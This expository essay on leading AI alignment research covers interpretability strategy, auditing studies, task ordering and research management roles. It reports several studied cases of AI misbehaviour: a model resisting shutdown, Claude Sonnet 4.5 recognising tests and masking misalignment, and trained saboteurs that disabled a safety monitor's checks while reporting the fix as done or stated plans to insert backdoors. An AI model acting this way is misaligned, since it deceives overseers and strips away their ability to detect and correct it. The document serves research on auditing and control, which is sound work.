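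If that was the explanation, telling the model which instruction mattered more should stop the resistance. The team added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini complied every time. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

The prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence than a plausible story about the model's reasoning. But the explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group that also studies shutdown resistance, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

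### Why this judgment takes so long to learn

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that feedback takes minutes or hours for code, days or weeks for designing an experiment, and months for choosing a project. He compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs a lot of good data. Someone who runs code ten times a day gets more than 2,000 results a year to learn from, but only three about choosing projects if each project takes four months. The team needed more than a year to get one such result from its work on SAEs.

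Even that result was hard to learn from. After the tests, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on new jailbreaks. The SAEs might have been bad, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the prediction might have been wrong from the start. Nanda concluded that he should be much less confident that he can predict which fancy techniques will matter. The team learned this despite good advice from Shah, whom the December post thanks for having been right about many of its points well before the team was.

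Two-week limits give researchers more practice, because someone who makes a real decision at the end of each one can learn from about 25 decisions a year. But they mostly practice judging whether an approach works on a proxy task. It takes much longer to find out whether the task was worth solving, especially if the answer depends on models that don't exist yet.

A strict limit can also end good projects too early. According to the post, Jack Lindsey's small interpretability team at Anthropic follows its curiosity for longer and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant character, which raised practical questions such as whether strengthening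 it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team accepts that Lindsey's team can work this way because it has great research taste and early access to new models, where there is often something interesting to find, but a new lead usually has neither advantage.

### Objections

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the harmful prompt test was a poor way to judge SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe, because the test measures whether a detector generalizes better when it relies on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that many results together had changed his mind, and that a tool which fails at a task people care about has a real weakness, whatever the cause. Marks seems to be right about the test, but the decision also depended on other results.

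Marks also thought that some of the evidence should lower people's confidence in interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used as a classifier can detect harmful intent without anyone understanding the model, so its success suggests that the task didn't need interpretability. The team moved some way towards this view, and by December it no longer cared whether its work counted as mechanistic interpretability.

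Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when no dataset can isolate the thought that researchers want to find. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. If the two agree in every available example, researchers can't train a probe to tell them apart. Another researcher doubted that this would happen often if people put serious effort into creating the data.

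The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo had a more basic objection to choosing research by its expected usefulness. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and he thinks looking for a payoff within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the most important breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it. But it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. Its members disagree about how much undirected work to do.

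Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He agrees that researchers need frequent feedback but thinks ambitious work can provide it. One measure is how little of a network is needed to explain a behavior. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behavior needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it had trained to be easy to understand, so the comparison is not exact. Gao also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. A critic replied that a human can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that an explanation that omits some of it can't rule out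 hidden structure elsewhere.

A proxy task can stop tracking its goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review, broadly supports the team's approach but finds no method in it for noticing when this happens. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that improving the score crowds out understanding. The team had seen part of this problem. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now," and tells researchers to keep trying to break their own proxies.

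One of the team's favorite examples shows how hard that can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognized that they were tests. Anthropic researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations, then subtracted it to weaken that recognition. The measured rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The higher rate may be more accurate, but subtracting the direction could also have made the model behave worse for some other reason. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check.

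### Results in 2026

Later evidence supports the team's doubts about its old measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though their copies captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A team could therefore have kept improving its copies while missing most of the features.

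The case against ambitious interpretability is less secure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. He reports that in image models with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and predicted.

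If this holds up, researchers could study networks directly, so SAEs would matter less and full understanding might be closer than Nanda's team assumed. Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and both works come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the research during talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with the company. Readable neurons still have to beat simpler methods at something useful to meet the standard Nanda's team now uses.

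Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to start the enthusiasm for SAEs, has moved in the same direction as Nanda's. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted from trying to understand models fully to work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so Lindsey expects researchers to need tools that read activations directly. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown in 2025, but it may not explain a similar case in a newer model.

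## How an Anthropic auditing study was scoped and run

A team that has chosen a research direction still has to scope its projects. Teams rarely publish a record of their scoping decisions, so outsiders usually have to infer the reasons for them from the finished paper and, sometimes, a statement of who contributed what.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is a small Anthropic study with a design simple enough to infer a good deal from. It tested the company's alignment audits, in which Anthropic checks a model for hidden or unintended behavior before releasing it.

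### The question and the game

Anthropic's existing Claude models help develop the next ones by writing research code, generating training data, monitoring other AI agents and helping assess new models. A model could sabotage this work by inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. The company had argued in a risk report that its current models were unlikely to do this, and cited its audits as evidence. But the audits are good evidence only if they would catch a model that was likely to sabotage the work, so the team set out to test whether they would.

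In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave and auditors who don't know what the group did try to find out. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, as described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

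Marks also worked on the 2026 game, which used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them saboteurs and two benign controls. One saboteur learned from examples of flagrant sabotage of Anthropic's work, and the other two learned from examples that were meant to be subtle, though some were obvious.

An automated auditing agent called Petri then tested all five models with the settings of a real audit, which produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Finally, Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

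### What the auditor found

Bowman identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign models. In one transcript, the model receives a request to fix a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory and crashing. The model edits the monitor so that it no longer checks for any signs of misalignment, then reports that it has fixed the problem.

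Five models is a small sample. Someone who flipped a coin for each would get all five right about once in 32 tries. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the score, because some of those actions are hard to explain as honest mistakes.

The automated agent, Petri, would have failed on its own, because its overall report and average scores identified only the flagrant saboteur. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its notes on single transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them, because all five models often misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

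Some features of the game made it harder than a real audit and others made it easier. It was harder because the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released. If the benign models had behaved as well, Bowman would have been able to identify the saboteurs immediately from their scores. It was easier because the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them. He still missed some evidence. When researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

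### The scoping decisions

Treutlein and colleagues explain some of their choices, but most of the reasons that follow are inferences from the design. The most important choice was to test only overt saboteurs, models the team had not trained to hide what they were doing. Hidden sabotage is more worrying, and the team lists harder versions for later work, in which models could underperform in ways that look like honest mistakes, conceal their aims, or behave well whenever they recognize a test.

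Starting with the easy case makes sense because an audit that misses an open saboteur will almost certainly miss a hidden one. If the audit had failed, Anthropic would have needed to fix it before anyone trained a saboteur that was harder to detect. If the team had started with a hidden saboteur and the audit had failed, they couldn't have known whether the model's concealment was responsible or the audit would have missed any saboteur. The drawback of starting with the easy case is that success is only weak evidence that the audit would work on the models people fear most. The word "overt" in the title limits the claim to what the team tested.

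The auditor could fail by missing a saboteur or by accusing a benign model. Without the two benign controls, an auditor who suspected every model would have got a perfect score. The team kept Petri's production settings instead of improving the audit first, and chose an auditor who works on real audits, so the result applies fairly directly to how the company audits its models.

The design also divided the work. Bowman could not know which models were saboteurs, so other people had to train them. They could make the three saboteurs separately, so a problem with one training method would not have stopped work on the others. The audit had to wait until the models were ready.

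### Contribution statements

The post has no statement of who did what, and it makes only Bowman's role, as auditor, clear. Treutlein is the first author and Marks the last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has often supervised it, so Treutlein probably ran the project and Marks probably oversaw it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a paper about models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, gives a much fuller record of a larger game. Jordan Taylor, the paper's first author, built one of the five models, drafted the rules, worked on the follow-up experiments and helped write the first draft. Three colleagues built the other four models. Among the auditors, Oliver Makins led the work on prompts and transcripts, Satvik Golechha led the work on probes, and Thomas Read led the strategies that involved further training.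 Another researcher refereed and oversaw the game.

At least five people led some part of the study. Taylor and the referee seem closest to research leads for the whole project, since they shaped the game the others played. Makins, Golechha and Read each directed one line of work, which is a manageable way for a contributor to start leading.

The team also played a trial game before the final one, and Read was the only auditor who took part in both. Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so a rehearsal is a sensible way to find bad rules before the result counts. (That is a likely reason for the trial, not one the statement gives.)

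Some statements also credit research direction and people management to different people. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders that Anthropic first released in 2024, credits Tom Henighan with leading the project. Chris Olah gave high-level research guidance, and Shan Carter managed the interpretability team. Four people, including Henighan, coordinated individual sections of the paper.

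*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists its authors' contributions by type. Stephen Barrett helped conceive the project, helped develop its method, and supervised the work. The four people who carried out the investigation are not credited with conceiving the project or developing its method. This is close to the standard division between a lead and contributors, but many projects divide these roles less clearly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the author who managed the project and advised three collaborators also drafted parts of the paper, and two other authors advised the same collaborators.

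The word "lead" is not a reliable guide to a person's role in these statements. Three people led *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) together and ran the vast majority of the experiments. Robert West, listed as "primary senior lead," gave them close input throughout. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), a fellow was the "lead author" and an adviser was the "project lead/advisor," so both could truthfully say in job interviews that they led the project. They came up with the main hypotheses together, and the fellow developed most of the experimental design.

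Contribution statements are better evidence than author order, but authors write them about themselves and list tasks more often than decisions. None of these statements identifies who dropped an experiment or narrowed a claim. A hiring manager could use one to choose interview questions, such as which of the project's hypotheses the candidate proposed and what the candidate would have cut.

### What to ask for at each stage

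Nanda divides the work after choosing a problem into exploring, understanding and distilling. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, teaches nearly the same three stages in its course. Each stage has a different aim, so a lead who asks contributors for the same thing every week will sometimes ask for the wrong thing.

Exploring means learning enough about a problem to know which questions to ask. Nanda advises researchers to run many quick experiments, look at the data in several ways and keep a document of the most interesting results. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck here because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis. A lead who demands one too early makes this worse, and would do better to ask what the contributor has learned since the last meeting and what surprised them. If the contributor has learned nothing, they should try something different, even if the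 current experiment isn't finished.

The understanding stage starts when the team can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count against it. The lead should then ask for the most plausible rival explanation and an experiment that could distinguish it from the hypothesis. Contributors also need to check for bugs and compare their method with a strong, simple baseline. The contributor who distrusted the pasted sabotage in the invented monitoring project was at this stage. Nanda guesses from experience that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't skeptical enough.

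Distilling means reducing the results to a few specific claims and gathering enough evidence to persuade a skeptic, which takes more than the researchers needed to convince themselves. A lead can ask for a short list of the claims, each with its evidence and the best objection to it. Nanda typically recommends that his fellows start distilling about a month before a conference deadline, because people often discover missing experiments, or realize they don't understand their own result, only when they write it up.

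A strange result can show that the hypothesis made no sense and send a team back to exploring. The lead has to allow this, even with a deadline approaching. Published papers leave out most of this backtracking. For instance, Treutlein and colleagues describe a finished game but not how many ideas they tried before it.

### Which step to do first

A lead also has to decide the order of the work. Time spent on the easy parts is wasted if the hard part then turns out to be impossible. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to start with the easy parts, and in a 2018 essay he recalls making little progress for more than a year. After he changed his approach, he finished a project every four months on average, though he had changed other things too. His principle is to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, which often means starting with the task that has the highest chance of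 revealing a failure per week of work.

Suppose a project has two steps that must both succeed. Step A takes 10 weeks and has a 90 percent chance of success. Step B takes 1 week and has a 50 percent chance. The team abandons the project as soon as either step fails.

If the team starts with A, it always spends 10 weeks on it, and 90 percent of the time it goes on to spend a week on B. The expected time is:

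10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 weeks

If it starts with B, it always spends 1 week, and half the time it goes on to spend 10 weeks on A:

1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 weeks

The project has a 45 percent chance of success in either order and takes 11 weeks if it succeeds. Starting with B saves time only because the team learns sooner if the project will fail.

To get a general rule, let p be a step's chance of success and t the time it takes. Doing A first costs t_A + p_A × t_B, and doing B first costs t_B + p_B × t_A. Rearranging the two shows that A should go first if:

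(1 − p_A) / t_A > (1 − p_B) / t_B

The team should therefore rank steps by (1 − p) / t, the chance of failure per week of work, and start with the highest. Step A scores 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 and step B scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so B comes first. The same rule works for longer lists, because swapping any two adjacent steps that are out of order lowers the expected time.

The estimates don't have to be accurate. In this example, B should go first unless its chance of success is above 99 percent, so a lead who can't tell 40 percent from 70 percent would still choose the right order. Most people would also guess that a 10-week step is the serious risk in a project, and here it is B.

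The rule assumes that the team learns whether a step has failed only when the step ends. For failures that could show up at any moment, Steinhardt ranks steps by ln(1/p) / t, which can give a different order. In one of his examples, a 30-minute task has a 90 percent chance of success and a 4-hour task has a 40 percent chance. The first formula puts the short task first and the second puts the long one first. Under the first formula's assumption, the wrong order adds only six minutes to a job that takes about four hours, so a lead can ignore differences this small.

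A more important assumption is that the steps can be done in either order. This wasn't true in the auditing study, because a saboteur has to be trained before anyone can audit it. Steinhardt's answer is to look for a quick way to test whether each step will work before doing any of them properly. A researcher who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. Before training anything, a team planning an auditing game could instruct an ordinary model to commit sabotage and see whether the auditing agent notices.

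The rule also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, that any failure ends the project, and that a partly finished project is worth nothing. In practice, teams often try again after a failure, and a finished step can be valuable by itself. For example, a team that trains good saboteurs can release them for other researchers to study, even if its own audit goes badly. The lead then has a reason to do the valuable step early, even if it is slow and unlikely to fail.

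### When the cheap test is wrong

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know which tools help an AI agent audit another model. To find out, they had to combine cheap tests with very expensive ones. They chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests, and trained four models with each, using different methods, for a total of 56 models. They then ran each of 13 combinations of tools 16 times on each model, for more than 11,000 investigations.

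The team couldn't run full investigations for every small change to a tool, so it set aside 12 models for development and used a quicker test on them. The test checked whether a tool's output contained information that would help an auditor find the hidden behavior. This let the team compare many versions before running full investigations.

In the full investigations, some tools that had done well in the quick test didn't help. An agent might rarely use a good tool, or might see a clue and not understand it. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder turned up features related to competitive programming, a good clue, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

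With only ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the model confessed to things it hadn't done and the agent followed these false leads. The published results cover all 14 behaviors, including the six the team used to develop its tools, so they may slightly overstate how well some tools work.

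A quick test can find only the failures it measures, so a lead who relies on one should occasionally run the slower test too and check whether the results match. Nanda's team had a similar problem with its score for copying activations.

*AuditBench* also shows when a narrow scope is a mistake. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the same tools made agents slightly worse on average. A team that had tested only the easy models would have recommended the tools. Comparing tools takes many more models than the five Treutlein and colleagues used, which were enough because they only wanted to know whether one existing audit could catch an open saboteur.

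Anthropic has continued to use agents as auditors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave agents a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. Agents with this tool were better at finding what caused the model from the 2025 game to misbehave.

### Ethan Perez's rules for junior collaborators

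Ethan Perez of Anthropic has turned Steinhardt's principle into detailed instructions for people he supervises, many of them new to research. His guide, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, covers experiments on language models but not interpretability. When he assesses a collaborator, he gives roughly 70 percent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, 20 percent to driving the project's direction, and 10 percent to clear communication and things like being a good teammate. He gives execution even more weight on someone's first project, which he has often scoped himself.

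He wants collaborators to try the quickest version of an idea first. They should begin by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then add examples of what they want to the prompt. If that isn't enough, they can generate many answers and keep the best. Training a model comes later, and reinforcement learning is usually the last resort. He also tells people to keep experiments they run often under about 16 hours, so they can start one in the evening and plan the next in the morning. A smaller model or a test set of 300 to 1,000 examples often makes this possible.

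Perez asks for a short update after each full day of work, covering what the person did, what they plan to do next and what is slowing them down. This lets him notice a wrong turn before the weekly meeting. He may take days to reply, though, and one of his fellows said the people Perez supervises ask for too few extra meetings.

At the weekly meeting, collaborators present their results and a ranked list of next steps. Perez points out that other people, who know the results less well, find it easier to rank a list than to come up with one. The list also gives a junior researcher regular practice at making a lead's decisions, with quick feedback from someone more experienced. He would like his collaborators' proposals to become better than his own, so that he only has to approve them. He thinks most people can get good at most of his criteria within 6 to 18 months, but this is his impression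 from people he has worked with, many of whom he had chosen.

Perez and Steinhardt disagree most about what to do after a failure. Steinhardt thinks a failed experiment reveals little by itself, because the researcher may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea. He wants to know why it failed, and he looks for an argument that rules out the whole approach. He says he now runs short of ideas before he runs short of time to test them. Perez expects many reasonable ideas to fail for no obvious reason, and says the fifth or twentieth idea on the list may be the first that works. He would rather try them all quickly, and change projects if the results stop being interesting.

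One commenter on the guide preferred the faster approach for alignment experiments, arguing that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that an abstract idea about deep learning can't work. Perez agreed that speed helps, but added that language models change so quickly that researchers can usually find an easier problem instead of staying stuck on a hard one.

Perez's approach also requires less judgment from a new lead. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he tells the interviewer Henry Sleight that he doesn't think his intuitions about alignment are particularly strong, so he tends to try an idea and see whether it works. That works well if a contributor can test an idea in a day. If the next test takes 10 weeks, or needs human auditors who can't repeat the same auditing game, the lead should spend the first few days looking for a reason it will fail.

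## Management and senior-researcher tracks at AI labs and MATS

Ethan Perez chooses problems for his junior collaborators, follows their work each week and assesses how well they do it. On a larger team, these jobs can be too much for one person, especially when hiring, pay and promotions are added. Some organizations have therefore split them up, so two people who both say they lead a research team may do very different work.

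The table compares four ways of dividing the work. Most of the evidence comes from job adverts, which show how an employer plans to divide the work, not how it is divided in practice. Adverts also rarely explain how people earn promotion, so the last column is partly inferred from the duties listed.

| Arrangement | Who decides the research | Who reviews the researchers' performance | What promotion rewards |
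|---|---|---|---|
| One person leads and manages | The lead | The lead | The whole team's results, including how its members develop |
| A research lead paired with a people manager | Mainly the research lead | The people manager, who needs the lead's opinion of the work | For the lead, good direction; for the manager, a team that hires well and delivers |
| A senior contributor with no reports | The contributor, within the team's agenda | The contributor's own manager | Technical scope and influence |
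| A research manager who supports researchers | The researchers and their mentor or lead | Somebody else, since the research manager's job is to coach | Responsibility for other research managers and for running programs |

### One person who leads and manages

Neel Nanda's job at Google DeepMind combines research leadership with people management. The main advantage is that the person who judges the work also understands it. In the invented monitoring project, a contributor distrusted a promising result, and redoing the experiment took nine days. A manager who had seen only the schedule might record a missed deadline, but a lead who also wrote the contributor's performance review would know that the delay had saved the paper.

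Labs also advertise jobs like this outside interpretability. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineering Manager* leads teams working on responsible AI development and defines their technical direction. Anthropic's *Technical Lead Manager, Model Quality* works on the company's coding product, which is not alignment work. This manager is responsible for the technical plan, hires and supports a team of engineers, and stays closely involved with the code.

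The drawback is that nobody can take one part of the job without the other. A researcher with excellent taste who dreads telling people their work isn't good enough must either do it anyway or give up directing the team.

### A research lead paired with a people manager

Anthropic's interpretability team preferred to split leadership between a technical lead and a team manager. According to its 2024 job advert, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, such a team needs leadership in engineering, research, project management and people management, and one person can't sustain all four on a larger team. The manager looked after careers, performance, hiring and relations with other teams. The lead had the main responsibility for research direction, and the two set priorities together. Anthropic described this as the default and said other ways of splitting the work had also succeeded.

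In April 2024 the team called managers the most important role it was hiring for. It expected a shortage of managers to limit its growth, and was struggling to fill the role because it wanted people who had worked in a research or engineering environment, enjoyed managing, and were enthusiastic about its agenda. In the advert, the team asked for at least two years of management experience, but listed a year of technical experience only as something strong candidates might have.

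Judging by vacancies, that shortage is over. By January 2026, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* said that the team had no open manager posts and was hiring research engineers and research scientists instead. Anthropic still had none in March. The team may have found its managers, promoted its own researchers or decided that it needed fewer.

Anthropic also rewrote the job description. The 2026 version asks for a background in machine learning or a related technical field, and expects the manager to maintain a deep understanding of the team's work. It no longer says that the manager is not primarily responsible for research direction, and the manager now works on direction with the research lead, so the two roles overlap more. A likely reason is that the manager now has to keep up the speed and quality of the team's work, and it is hard to tell whether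 a week was useful without understanding the experiments.

The 2026 advert calls the manager's partner an "individual contributor research lead." Many companies use "individual contributor" for anyone without direct reports, including people who direct a lot of other people's work. The advert names Chris Olah as the team's research lead, and the contribution statement for *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows a similar division of roles between him and Shan Carter.

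Anthropic has also separated technical leadership from people management outside alignment. In one 2026 advert for a technical lead, the lead is responsible for the technical roadmap, and an engineering manager is responsible for hiring and people development.

Google DeepMind has also separated people managers from research leads, according to MATS staff who discussed the shortage of managers in 2024. They saw this as a way to make management jobs less demanding and so easier to fill. The company doesn't apply the split everywhere, since Nanda does both jobs. However, he had planned to divide them with Arthur Conmy for one recruit.

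A lead and a people manager have to share a lot of information to work well as a pair. Suppose the lead in the monitoring project had a people manager as a partner. In the third month, the two contributors disagree about what the paper should do, and the lead chooses one contributor's plan. At review time, the manager sees whose plan went into the paper, but only the lead can explain that the other contributor's argument was good and improved the final experiment. If the lead doesn't explain this, the manager may teach people that it is safer to agree with the lead.

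The lead may also have less authority than it seems. If the manager assigns people to projects and moves a contributor to an understaffed project halfway through, the lead can still choose the research but no longer has the people to do it. Anyone considering either role should ask who decides whether a contributor can be moved mid-project.

### Senior contributors and program managers at OpenAI

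A senior individual contributor is a researcher promoted for technical scope and influence who has no direct reports. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role is close to this, though the advert gives no level. The team studies how to train models to follow what users mean and to report their own failures honestly. OpenAI wants researchers who can turn ambiguous questions into measurable experiments without close day-to-day guidance, and who will help put successful methods into the models it releases.

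Turning an ambiguous question into an experiment is scoping, one of the four abilities of a research lead. The advert doesn't list hiring people, reviewing them or helping them develop. A researcher could therefore do well in this job for years and get plenty of practice at choosing experiments, some at choosing problems, and very little at making other people better researchers.

OpenAI gives much of the coordination to a separate program manager. The job posting, *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, describes someone who runs two to four special projects at a time, turns vague goals into plans with milestones and named owners, follows up on decisions, and does small jobs such as scheduling meetings. The projects can include fellowships, outside collaborations and review processes. OpenAI asks for at least four years of experience in program management, operations or similar work, and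 treats experience with machine learning or safety research teams as a bonus.

The problems a program manager defines are mostly about how the organization works. For example, a program manager can make a good decision about whether a safety review needs three steps or five without knowing whether an experiment's baseline is fair.

OpenAI advertises a salary of $250,000 to $445,000 for the researcher and $162,000 to $240,000 for the program manager, plus equity for both. The lowest researcher salary is above the highest program manager salary, so a researcher who became a program manager would probably take a pay cut. The gap may reflect competition for people who can train large models more than how much OpenAI values coordination.

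Managing people pays better than managing programs, if the two companies are comparable. Anthropic advertised $320,000 to $485,000 for its interpretability managers in 2024. The range was $340,000 to $425,000 in January 2026 and $350,000 to $500,000 by March. These ranges, which cover salary alone, suggest that a lab can pay a people manager roughly as much as a researcher, which matters if it wants researchers to choose between the two kinds of work on their merits.

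In the 2024 advert, Anthropic said that where a person's pay falls within the range depends partly on their position on its internal performance ladders. It said it places new recruits by experience, education and performance in interviews or a work trial, but it didn't explain how existing employees move up.

### The research manager's job at MATS

MATS's research managers leave the direction of the research to fellows and their mentors. *About my Job*, a first-person account by someone who did this work in London in 2025, describes a weekly meeting of about half an hour with each fellow and roughly another hour of follow-up. In the meeting, the manager and fellow review progress, discuss planned experiments, set goals for the week, and prepare for the fellow's next conversation with the mentor. The follow-up can include commenting on a draft, helping with a job application, or sorting out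 a computing problem. Some fellows want much less support and use the meeting only to report progress.

These hours help explain why organizations split the job. Nanda spends six hours a week supervising eight fellows in pairs. A research manager who gave each fellow an hour and a half a week would spend 12 hours. One person doing both would spend 18 hours a week before doing any research, hiring anyone or talking to the rest of the company.

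*About my Job* is by a research manager who studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. It includes a self-assessment in which research managers divide 15 points among their strengths. This manager put six into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching, and reports that colleagues divided theirs very differently.

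This manager found it easy to support fellows but had to make a deliberate effort to challenge them. A manager who encourages too much and criticizes too little early on can let a fellow pursue an unproductive direction and run uninformative experiments. Asking good questions can prevent some of this, even when the manager doesn't understand the details, because fellows sometimes notice that their priorities for the week don't make sense when they have to explain them.

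According to *Research Manager* (2026), MATS now looks for research managers with two to five years of experience in some mix of project, research or people management, technical research, policy work and mentoring. Managers can specialize in theory, engineering, management or communication. One with a background in theory might comment on a project's direction, while one with an engineering background might help fellows become better programmers. Some managers have co-authored papers they supported. The line between research management and research supervision is therefore loose, especially in the extension that follows the main program, but the mentor is still the main source of research guidance.

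Promotion takes research managers away from the research. A senior research manager at MATS leads one to four other research managers. *About my Job* describes a manager who, after this promotion, had half as many fellows and spent less than half the week on direct research management. The rest of the week went to supporting other managers, hiring, events and internal projects. The manager often found this work less rewarding than time with fellows, though it might have done more good, and later left to continue in research management at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

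MATS pays research managers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London, and senior ones up to $200,000 or £150,000. London pay seems to have risen quickly. An earlier MATS advert, *Research Manager*, offered £30 to £45 an hour, or about £62,000 to £94,000 for a full year of 40-hour weeks, and both ends of the new range are more than a third higher. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that runs its own fellowships, offers $100,000 to $145,000 in its advert *Research Manager, AI Safety* for a post that is 70 percent research management and 30 percent program management.

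### How much technical judgment the job needs

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) argues that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that experienced project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. The role is hard to fill because it calls for management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with AI safety, and because people who care about the problem usually want to do the research themselves. The article draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. He knows the job well, but he also employs research managers and benefits if more people apply.

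The claim is plausible for the job MATS describes but would be wrong about research leads. Job titles make the two roles easy to confuse. Anthropic now uses the title "research manager" for people managers in interpretability, who, unlike MATS's managers, are formally responsible for researchers' performance.

The monitoring project shows when technical judgment is needed. A good manager with no research background could have asked the contributor what else might explain the steep drop in the first week. That question might have been enough, because the contributor already suspected the pasted actions. But if the contributor had confidently said nothing else could explain it, the manager could not have told that this was wrong. A lead who knew how monitors work might have spotted the mismatch without help.

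Deciding what to do next is harder still. Once reading the record in short pieces had removed most of the drop, somebody had to realize that thinly spread sabotage was the case most likely to break the fix. No planning method produces that idea. A manager can make sure that the team discusses its options and decides on time, but the decision will be poor if nobody on the team has good research taste.

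Technical judgment has to come from whoever decides what the team studies, who need not be the person with the most authority over staff. A team with a strong research lead can work well under a people manager who has never published a paper, as long as the manager doesn't overrule the lead on research. Anthropic's 2024 advert relied on roughly this idea.

### Strong vision and willingness to compromise

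Employers sometimes have to choose between research judgment and the skills that keep a team together. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held anonymous interviews with 31 people, including researchers, organization leaders and funders. Several came from growing organizations and were looking for what MATS calls an amplifier, someone who multiplies other people's work through management and communication. Ideally, this person would also have strong research vision and taste, but the interviewees had noticed that people with these qualities seemed less skilled at collaborating and, in particular, less willing to compromise.

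They chose the collaborators because the posts required collaborative skills. Vision was helpful but not essential, since the existing leaders could supply it. They looked mainly for people with strong interpersonal skills and some familiarity with AI safety. They were wary of candidates with firm opinions on safety strategy who might not cooperate with the organization's current approach.

This is an impression from several people out of 31, and nobody measured either trait. The pattern could also appear among job candidates if vision and willingness to compromise were unrelated. If 20 of 100 people have strong vision and 20 are good at compromise, and the two traits are unrelated, then on average four people will have both strengths, 16 will have only vision, 16 will be good only at compromise, and 64 will have neither. An employer won't interview the 64. Among the remaining 36, only four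 of the 20 with strong vision are good at compromise, compared with all 16 of the others. The employer would conclude that vision makes people difficult, but the pattern comes from leaving the 64 off the shortlist.

There could still be a real connection. Someone convinced that a project is a mistake has more reason to refuse to work on it than someone with no opinion. The interviewees were also hiring for organizations that already had a direction, so a candidate who disagreed with it may have looked unwilling to compromise even if they would have been easy to work with elsewhere.

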